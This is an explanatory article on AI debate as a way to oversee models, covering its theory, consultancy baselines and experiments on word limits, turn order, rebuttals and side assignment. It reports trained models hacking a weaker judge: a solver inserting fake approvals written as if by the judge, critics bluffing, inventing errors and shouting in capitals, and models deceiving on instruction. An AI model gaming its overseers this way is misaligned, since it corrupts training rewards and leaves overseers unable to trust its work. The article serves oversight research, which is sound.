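# How restrictions on judges and advisors affect debate as a way to oversee AI

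## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and how it can be won without being right

In AI safety research, debate is a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a judge decides which one won. The judge may be a person or a smaller AI model, and knows less than the two systems or reasons less well. The verdict can settle the question, and it can also serve as a reward in training, so that over many debates the systems learn to give answers they can defend against an opponent.

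Researchers developed debate to address a problem they call scalable oversight. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or another model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores have to be accurate, but *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that human judges have limited skill and time. A judge who cannot check an answer can only reward how it looks. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings, teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

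Debate adds a second system with a reason to look for faults in the first one's answers. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate*, compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Jurors cannot do the experts' work, but they may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

### One debate, step by step

The basic game comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the paper behind that announcement. It runs as follows:

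1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each does best by maximising its own chance of the verdict.

An advisor is any party that recommends an answer to a human or machine judge. A debater is an advisor in a debate that is rewarded when the judge sides with it.

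The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. It does not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt quite sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, having forgotten about the passport.

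Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could apply. Two debaters who share a reward could therefore agree on a story that is consistent but false. In the zero-sum game, each debater gains by exposing the other. Whether that is enough depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter, and it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

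### One path through a large tree

The complete case for an answer contains every point in its favour, every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. Irving and colleagues picture it as a tree that branches at each turn and is far too large for anyone to read. In a debate, the judge sees a single path through the tree, from the opening answers to one last disputed statement.

The judge can learn something about the whole tree from a single path because the debaters chose that path. Bob could attack any part of Alice's answer, and if he is a strong debater who wants to win, he attacked the weakest part. If the answer survives there, the judge has some reason to think it would have survived elsewhere. The paper compares this to Go. An amateur cannot tell whether an opening move is good, since that depends on all the games that could follow, but can watch two strong players play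 out one game and count the score.

This means a judge must decide debates in some odd ways. A debater who changes their answer loses, because if Alice responds to the Bali proposal with "no, Hawaii", she concedes that Bali beats Alaska. A debater also loses if one of their points is refuted, no matter how many sound points they made. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers are penalized for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues admit that human judges may find their rule unnatural, and may keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point even after the opponent shows that the debater misled them on another.

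The argument has a mathematical version. Replace the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If one advisor hands it a proposed solution x to check, it reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify though perhaps very slow to find. Let an opponent reply with y, and the test becomes

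∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words: for the question q, is there a statement by Alice that the judge accepts whatever Bob says next? Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and the set of answerable questions grows or at least does not shrink. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

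Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰. No judge can test all of the roughly 10⁶⁰ numbers in that range. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 200 rounds, the dispute has shrunk to whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction along the way and then test that number.

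The same example shows what the theorem assumes. First, the debaters play optimally. If Bob once points to a half that Alice counted correctly, she can win with a false total. Second, the debaters have unlimited computing power, because Bob can only find the false half if he knows the true counts. Third, the judge is right at the last step. If the judge gets the primality test wrong, the verdict is wrong, and nothing in the previous 200 rounds corrects it. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

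Later researchers have questioned these assumptions. Buhl and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether debate works for debaters with limited computing power. One known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a wrong argument of many steps whose flaw neither debater can locate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raise the more basic objection that training will not necessarily find a winning strategy just because one exists. They also doubt that an AI system's advantage over people will be mainly raw computation, and think it is more likely to be knowledge about the world that the system has learned and people have not.

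In their model, the debaters learn the judge's standard only from the verdicts and never see the correct answers. For any constant d greater than 1, problems can be constructed on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes under a perfect judge, but k corrupted verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k corrupted labels lead to about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. The constructed problems are worst cases and don't provide an estimate for a real training run, but they suggest that occasional judge errors may do more damage in training than one would expect from the 2018 theorem, which doesn't involve learning.

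### Consultancy, and what the judge lacks

To test whether the opponent in a debate helps, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, which has no opponent. A single advisor, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. In their version, the experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where a rater also faces one unreliable expert.

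The judges had to answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisors could read. Human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between human debaters and 74% of the time after consultancies. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do better. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had missed an argument or a piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the experimenters found no difference between debate and consultancy.

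Debate beat consultancy on every task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), but, as the paper acknowledges, a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the consultant defend its own answer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy also occurs outside the laboratory, whenever a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer.

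Experiments also differ in how they make the judge weaker than the advisors. In an information gap, the advisors can read material that the judge cannot, as with the hidden stories. Irving and colleagues also used an information gap in a small image experiment in 2018, and described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In a capability gap, everyone sees the same material but the advisors reason better. In the work of Elasky and colleagues, the judge could see both the programming problem and the proposed program, but was a weaker programmer than the advisors.

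The distinction affects how to interpret any result, because under an information gap, debate can help just by giving the judge evidence. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the judge can follow an argument beyond its own ability. In a 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat the judge's unaided answers when the judge lacked the source text, but gave little or no advantage when the judge lacked only skill. Kenton and colleagues expect advanced AI to eventually differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as knowledge, so the capability gap is the closer model of the eventual problem and also the harder test.

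### Debate for answering and debate for training

A group that wants an answer can run a debate, read the verdict and act on it. In training, the developer instead runs a great many debates, uses the verdicts as rewards, and then usually drops the debate altogether. Irving and colleagues noted that a trained system can stop after step 2, once it has given its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the same plan in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about a training experiment at Google DeepMind. At deployment, they keep only the first response from Alice, the debater who proposes solutions. The other debater, Bob, is a critic, whose task is to argue against Alice's solutions. They would regard the game as working correctly even if Bob lied, as long as Alice's solutions were right.

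Many experiments have tested only the first use, as a cheaper substitute for the second. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for their 2024 study but trained none of the models as debaters. They acknowledged this limitation, since in theory debate gives accurate supervision only when the debaters have converged in training. A judge's mistake produces one wrong answer when the verdict only answers a question, but in training the model learns from it. Elasky and colleagues point out that the direction of the mistake then matters, because accepting bad work teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting good work only withholds a reward.

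### Cheap wins and judge hacking

An advisor can win a debate by doing something easier than being right. Suppose a town clerk must decide whether a planned footbridge will hold 200 people. One debater says it will and gives a correct four-line calculation. The other says it won't and fills three pages, much of it in bold, with warnings about "unmodelled resonance" but no figures. The clerk can't assess resonance, finds the longer answer more thorough, and rules against the bridge. The second debater has won through length, emphasis and bluff, without identifying a flaw. An ambiguous term or an obfuscated argument might have worked just as well.

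One such verdict could be bad luck, but training makes whatever preceded a win more frequent, including bold type, because the algorithm receives only the verdict and not the reason for it. Random mistakes by the judge tend to average out over many debates, but systematic ones do not, and a model that makes thousands of attempts will eventually find them. If the judge is frozen, meaning that nobody updates it while the debaters train against it, its weaknesses stay the same throughout training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. This is a conjecture, but every model that they trained alone against an AI judge learned to fool it.

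Judge hacking occurs when a model learns in training to win over the judge without being right, so that its reward from the judge rises while its correctness, or the judge's own accuracy, falls. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper on the DeepMind experiment. They used competition-style mathematics problems for which they had the answer key, but kept the key out of the debate training. The judge was a frozen, weaker model that voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. When a single model trained against this judge, its reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose briefly and then declined. The judge's verdicts also became less accurate. On a task without an answer key, the developer would have seen only the rising reward.

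With a critic added, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, modestly above the lone model's peak of 72.6%. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the lone model. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because nobody without an answer key could have known when the lone model's accuracy peaked and stopped training there.

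But the critic also tries to persuade the same frozen judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate. Even with a limit, its critiques mixed real objections with text in capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Kenton and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the designer restricts the players.

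### Where a rule can bite

Theorists already think of debate in terms of such restrictions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. A designer also controls what the judge sees before evaluating the arguments.

Each of these restrictions would have changed the footbridge case. A rule on the advisors might have capped the objector's pages, or let the other side question it and hold it to its replies. A rule on the judge's information might have removed the bold type, or given the clerk the engineering code that both debaters relied on. A rule on the verdict might have told the clerk to disregard any objection without a figure, or passed the decision to several clerks. Each restriction also has a drawback. For example, if the objector had been right about the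 resonance and needed all three pages to show it, a page limit would have prevented it from making its case.

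## Limits on the length, number and order of turns

In the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, training worked only when critiques had a word limit. Kenton and colleagues found that the accuracy of the solutions collapsed in the early runs without a limit, where the critic won almost every debate. Accuracy did not collapse when they limited critiques to 150 words. A designer also has to choose how many turns each side gets and who speaks last. There is less evidence on these choices, and the effect of an extra turn seems to depend on the task and the judge.

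### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, with a different prompt for each role. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which got 66.7% of the held-out problems right when it solved them by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

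Alice and Bob both reason privately before they write. Alice's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that she receives, and Bob's is the remaining share, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and him 0.25. In a longer version of the game, Alice also writes a rebuttal before the judge votes.

Training on a game with several turns needs a way to credit the verdict to a particular turn. For each question, the algorithm picks one turn at random and plays the debate once up to that point. It then generates several versions of the chosen turn, plays each through to a verdict, and updates the model on those versions only. Each added turn therefore reduces the share of training examples that improve Alice's solutions, from about half with two turns to about a third with three. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game stable.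 As a result, debate took longer to reach its peak than training against the judge alone.

### The word limit

The word limit applied only to the parts of critiques and rebuttals that the other player and the judge could read. It did not apply to Alice's solutions or to anyone's private reasoning, so Bob could search for an error for as long as he liked but had to report it briefly.

Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the reward enforced it with a deduction proportional to the excess. In symbols, Bob's reward was

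(1 − r) − λ · max(0, w − L),

where w is the length of his critique in words, L is the limit, and λ sets the price of each extra word. Since the deduction is gradual, Bob can still profit from running over if the extra words win enough votes. Each vote is worth an eighth of a point, so λ has to be high enough that a page of padding costs more than it earns.

Without the limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and Kenton and colleagues attribute his success to the judge's bias towards longer texts. They don't explain in detail why accuracy then collapsed, but a likely reason is that Alice's reward no longer depended on whether her solution was correct. If Bob gets all eight votes whatever Alice has written, correct and incorrect solutions both earn zero, so training doesn't make correct ones more likely.

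Writing at length is also a trick that works on every question, so it is easy to learn. The researchers saw a related pattern when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for correct answers got much higher rewards on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics problems, possibly because the judge's weaknesses are the same across questions while mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that even a few questions on which the judge can be fooled might therefore have a large effect. By the same reasoning, a rule that blocks one general trick should help across the whole training set.

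The appendix describes one debate run at each limit, plus a fourth with a different prompt for Bob. Peak accuracy and the course of training were similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, and the debate runs differed from each other about as much as repeated runs of the judge-only training did, so the researchers pooled them. At 150 words, however, Bob became more aggressive, used more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held. With only one run per limit, a small effect on accuracy could easily go unnoticed. The runs also don't establish where training breaks down between 150 words and no limit, which presumably depends on the judge.

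### What debate gained under the limit

The figure of 45% for the share of the gap that debate closed comes from peak accuracy on held-out problems. It is the gain from adding Bob, divided by the gain from replacing the judge with the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the debate runs had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they mostly succeed or fail together depending on how hard the problem is. The figures also come from only four debate runs, three judge-only runs and one run on the answer key. However, comparing peaks favours the judge-only training, because a developer without the answer key would probably have stopped it after performance had started to fall.

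To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of correct answers rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Ordinary accuracy may not reveal that a judge has been hacked. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of them and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 75% of the time, but its MCC is only about 0.08 because it accepts nearly everything. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training, and adding Bob delayed that fall.

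A judge can deteriorate without making the solver less accurate. Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent experiment that also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other experiment's problems were easier. The starting model could already solve most of them, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

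Training can improve accuracy even while the critic misleads the judge because, according to Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose a critic gets the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns twice as much as a wrong one on average, so training will favour it. If the critic improves until both figures reach 100%, that advantage disappears. A developer who sees accuracy rising on test problems therefore can't assume that the critic isn't misleading the judge, and may be close to the point where the reward no longer favours correct solutions.

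### What each side learned

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments that approved her own solution and were written as if by the judge or Bob. According to Kenton and colleagues, she did this in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though it was instructed to ignore persuasive language.

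In one of the published samples, a secretary always types the letter on top of the pile. Nine letters arrive one by one during the day, and the secretary mentions at lunch that letter 8 is finished. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left, because she assumed that letter 9 would be on top of the pile after lunch. But letter 9 could also arrive later, after some or all of the others had been typed, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, for a total of 704. Alice then wrote several paragraphs in which an imaginary Bob found no flaws and an imaginary judge praised the logic. The real judge repeated her argument and accepted it.

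With a real Bob in the game, these behaviours did not appear even late in training, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob developed two main strategies. He pointed out steps that Alice had actually skipped or claims she had not justified, which the judge found convincing. He also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

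Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did, whatever his prompt said. One version called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that she was right. Bob became the same adversarial, nitpicking critic under both prompts, because in either case he received more reward when the judge ruled against Alice.

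The researchers tested this more directly by prompting Alice to deceive the judge with a wrong answer. At first she complied, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution mentioned that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training went on, she stopped following the instruction and reached about her usual peak accuracy. In another run, they also prompted Bob to mislead a deliberately weakened judge. He invented arithmetic errors, the judge believed him, and training never corrected this. Kenton and colleagues describe these prompts as a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

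These results suggest that debaters stop following a rule that exists only in the prompt if the reward favors breaking it. Alice stopped giving wrong answers because correct ones won more votes, and Bob kept making up errors because they won votes too. This is presumably why it matters that the word limit was in the reward as well as the prompt.

### What a short critique leaves out

A 100-word limit restricts explanation as much as bluster. Some errors are easy to explain within the limit. In one published sample, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and used the lowest value of a variable that her calculation allowed without checking that the variable could reach it. Bob replied that at that value a certain equation has only one real solution, while the problem requires three. The judge confirmed this and ruled against Alice. An error spread over several steps,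 or one that only shows up after a separate calculation, would be much harder to describe in 100 words. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that restricting Bob may also withhold some substantive critiques, so the judge could miss subtle flaws.

This was more of a problem because the judge was supposed to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Once Bob has exposed the fault, the judge can't rely on Alice's derivation and may have to solve the problem itself to know whether her answer is right. Kenton and colleagues note that this is much harder than confirming a single mistake and removes some of the advantage debate should have in theory. Bob could help by giving a full correct solution, but one would seldom fit in 50 or 150 words.

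A higher word limit might not be enough, though. In the main runs, Bob's reward levelled off early, so the researchers checked whether he was capable of more. They froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, he learned reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the frozen judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones better than he could convince the judge of the difference. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too erratic for Bob to learn from or too hard to change, and a higher word limit would fix neither problem. They see strong enough judges, or protocols that allow fuller arguments without inviting judge hacking, as a goal for future work.

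### Speaking last

Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's dominance to both the judge and the order of turns. Bob reads Alice's solution before writing his critique, so he can adapt to it, while Alice has to write a solution that will withstand any critique he might choose.

A made-up example separates this advantage from the question of who is right. Suppose Alice has the correct answer and can write it up briefly or in full. Bob can complain that the solution skips steps, or that nobody could follow it. The judge's eight votes divide as follows:

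| Votes for Alice, out of 8 | Bob says it skips steps | Bob says nobody could follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes a brief solution | 2 | 6 |
| Alice writes a full solution | 6 | 2 |

If Bob sees the solution first, he picks the complaint that suits it, and Alice gets two votes whatever she does. If they write at the same time, Alice can choose a format at random and expect four votes. If Alice could wait for Bob's complaint, she would get six. Her answer is correct in every case, and only the order has changed. In general, if J(a, c) is Alice's share of the votes for solution a and critique c, she can secure

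max over a of min over c of J(a, c)

when Bob moves second, and min over c of max over a of J(a, c) when she does. The second quantity is never smaller than the first. With simultaneous moves and random choices, the expected result lies somewhere between them.

Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of moving second, but they also remove most of the reason for having a critic, because a critic who has not read the solution can't find the mistake in it or attack its weakest point. Simultaneous turns are more useful when both debaters propose their own answers, or for closing statements after each has read what the other wrote.

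Kenton and colleagues regard part of Bob's advantage as debate working as intended. They want to keep only solutions so convincing that even an opponent who moves second can't defeat them. Some correct solutions will fail that test, but, as Elasky and colleagues argued, rejecting good work does less harm in training than accepting bad work. This defence holds only if good solutions survive more often than bad ones.

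The debater who speaks last also has an advantage, because nobody can answer a false claim made in the final turn. If Bob invents a quotation from Alice's solution and the debate ends there, the judge has to check the solution for it. In a longer debate, Bob could agree with Alice at first and save his accusation for the end. A designer can prevent this by giving Alice the final turn or by having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. The designer could also deduct reward from a critic when Alice shows that the objection is false, but someone would have to decide whether she has shown it.

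### Adding a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a rebuttal from Alice made no difference with the standard judge. They think this is because the judge was already doing well without it. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself.

With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal helped. The judge's verdicts deteriorated least with a solution, critique and rebuttal, more without the rebuttal, and most when Alice trained alone. Accuracy was also highest with the rebuttal and lowest when Alice trained alone. With the rebuttal, training against the weakened judge almost reached the accuracy of ordinary debate with the standard judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at about the same rate,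 so the researchers suspect that the speed of the decline matters more for accuracy than the starting level.

Against the weakened judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffs. He made up quotations, claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and put his accusations in bold and capital letters. In her rebuttals, Alice responded in kind, accusing Bob in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details than it had without the rebuttal. In one sample, Bob vaguely urged the judge to examine Alice's calculus. Alice replied in a few sentences that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly ruled in her favor.

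The rebuttal gives the judge more information, but it also takes the last word from Bob, and these runs don't separate the two effects. The instructions in this version told the judge to ignore who had spoken last, but that is weak protection, given how little the instruction to ignore persuasive language achieved against Alice alone.

Arcadia Alignment tested additional rounds more cheaply, using best-of-N selection, which imitates the pressure of training without changing the model. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct after reading each exchange. The group then calculated which solutions would come out on top if the solver picked the best of n attempts according to the judge. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the probability of picking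 the one with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% when n = 1. Selecting the critiques that hurt a solution most imitates a trained critic in the same way. Costs multiply with each round because every critique needs its own set of rebuttals. Three turns took about 52,500 calls to the debating model for each question, costing roughly $500.

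Arcadia Alignment's main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver and critic, a weaker open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge, and 28 questions, most of which Sonnet usually got wrong. On the ten programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the solver's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. But on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the rebuttal made the solver win more often and be right less often. The solver may have used the last word to talk the judge out of valid objections, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

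The group also checked whether the benefit came just from generating more text. It gave a solver without a critic extra room to think, equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still helped more on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean. So an additional turn can be a poor use of computation when the solver mostly needs more time to work. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from rebuttals with debaters that had not been trained or optimised in this way.

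The experiment covers so few questions that the differences between tasks are better treated as leads to follow up than as estimates. The set-up also made long critiques look worse than they need to be. The group switched off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to search for errors in front of the judge. It often announced several flaws, discovered that they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to doubt it. In the DeepMind game, Bob could search in private and submit only the result.

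### Variants that failed, and whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues tried several other rules, and most did the same as or worse than training against the judge alone. One was another length limit, under which they asked Alice to write her solution in numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect that following the format left Alice less capacity for the mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one also failed, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness and the model learned to exploit those preferences faster.

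In preliminary runs, allowing draws in the debate game performed about the same as having no critic, or worse. A plausible explanation is that a critic who can settle for a draw has less reason to keep looking for an error. Replacing the critic, Bob, with a frozen model that did not learn alongside the solver, Alice, also did not help. The researchers conclude that training the critic together with the solver is essential.

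Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that adding a critic helped, but that selecting the critic's strongest arguments made almost no further difference to average accuracy. According to a follow-up analysis published with the results, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's opinion over many of them, and little came from finding the most damaging one. Selection seemed to help only in programming debates with a rebuttal.

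The averages hide some variation between questions. Stronger selection helped on five of the ten programming questions because it favoured critiques that gave a specific input on which the program would fail. In one case, a program used a wrong formula for the expected length of a random walk. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a critique that had failed to find a counterexample, and no chance after one that claimed to have found one. The second critique correctly said that the formula fails for a centre point with two neighbours, but it gave the true value as 4 steps. The formula gives 6, and the correct value is 5. The judge either missed this error or ignored it. On another question, even the best critiques could not find a counterexample, and selection made the results worse.

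The two experiments may not contradict each other. Best-of-N selection works on one question at a time, so it can't show what happens when a solver learns a trick on one question and applies it to thousands of others. A frozen critic gives the solver a fixed opponent as well as a fixed judge, and over a long training run the solver has time to learn what that critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that training the critic may only start to help once the solver has learned to beat an untrained one, a point its experiment did not reach. But the DeepMind runs with frozen critics were preliminary, and an outside critic may have been a poor match for that solver. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs, which would be a more direct test.

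## Assigned sides, free choice and agreement between advisors

In the DeepMind runs, Bob earned reward only by turning the judge against Alice's solution, so he had to object even when she was right. A designer could instead assign sides at random, let one advisor choose a side, or let the advisors agree. Each rule creates a different difficulty for an advisor trying to tell the truth and leaves open a different easy way to win.

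| Rule | What a truthful advisor has to do | Cheap win |
|---|---|---|
| Sides assigned at random | Argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, about half the time | A false case that the judge can't refute |
| One advisor chooses its side | Nothing against its beliefs, though an opponent may have to attack a correct answer | Choosing the answer that is easier to sell |
| A critic must object to a proposal | As critic, find fault with correct solutions | A needless objection that sounds serious |
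| Advisors may agree | Nothing against its beliefs | A shared error, or collusion, that nobody attacks |

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a debate in which one model kept defending a wrong answer because it was not allowed to switch sides. The puzzle was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to say which of five intermediate results is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, and the rules required it to defend its first answer to the end. It kept returning to 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out one of the sevens. In the fourth round it admitted that Claude's solution was valid, but complained that fractions made it complicated. The judge ruled correctly, but in this case it could check the arithmetic.

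### Why a coin toss makes consultancy look worse

Suppose a judge is right with probability a when a consultant argues for the correct answer, and with probability b when the consultant argues for a wrong one. If the experimenters assign the side by coin toss, the judge's accuracy is

(a + b) / 2.

If the consultant defends its own answer and that answer is right with probability p, the judge's accuracy is

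p·a + (1 − p)·b,

which is higher by (p − ½)(a − b). With a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and p = 0.9, for example, accuracy is 65% under the coin toss and 85% under free choice. A debate protocol that scored 75% would beat the first kind of consultancy by ten points and lose to the other by ten, although the judge was equally good at spotting a false case in both. Debate suffers no such penalty from the coin toss, because the judge always hears one debater defend the correct answer.

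The formula slightly overstates the difference, because b probably falls under free choice. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges did worse against consultants who had chosen a wrong answer than against those who had been assigned one. They suspect this is because models choose wrongly on harder questions. In the example, though, accuracy would still be 83% even if b fell to 0.2.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should let the consultant choose its side instead of assigning it by coin toss, and that anyone proposing a debate protocol should check that it beats this simpler method. One of the researchers behind the earlier debate experiments replied that if a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always deferring to it, without supervising anything. A coin toss makes the consultant right only half the time, so it is easier to measure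 how much the judge learns from each method. Roger agreed that this helps with debugging debate, but said it doesn't answer how people should use an expert they don't trust. Debate's win over consultancy on every task in 2024 therefore shows that judges learned more from debate, but not whether a developer should prefer it to a consultant that picks its own side.

### Letting an advisor choose

In Roger's scheme, the advisor picks a side and argues for it, and its reward is the probability the judge then assigns to that side. After training, the developer takes the advisor's choice as the answer and no longer consults the judge. If the truth is easier to argue for, even an advisor inclined to mislead the judge gets a higher reward by telling the truth.

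Roger thinks this could beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the convincingness of a correct argument varies from case to case around an average of ε, and that of a wrong argument around −ε, both with standard deviation σ. If a debate simply compares one of each, the correct side wins with probability

Φ(√2 · ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When ε is a tenth of σ, this is only about 56%. An advisor that can't predict the noise does best by choosing the side with the higher average, which is always the correct one. The model assumes that hearing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is, which Roger admits is unrealistic.

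Free choice also lets an advisor work out the answer before committing to it. An advisor with an assigned side has little reason to do a long calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result would support the other side.

Akbir Khan, another debate researcher, objected that a lone advisor could argue plausibly either that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one argument might accept it. In a debate, the judge can compare the two. If the wrong answer is easier to argue persuasively on some kind of question, a trained advisor with free choice will pick it every time, whereas an advisor assigned a side by coin toss would argue for the correct answer half the time. Roger agreed that free choice would probably do worse than debate for very capable AI systems, but thought it an open empirical question when this would begin to matter.

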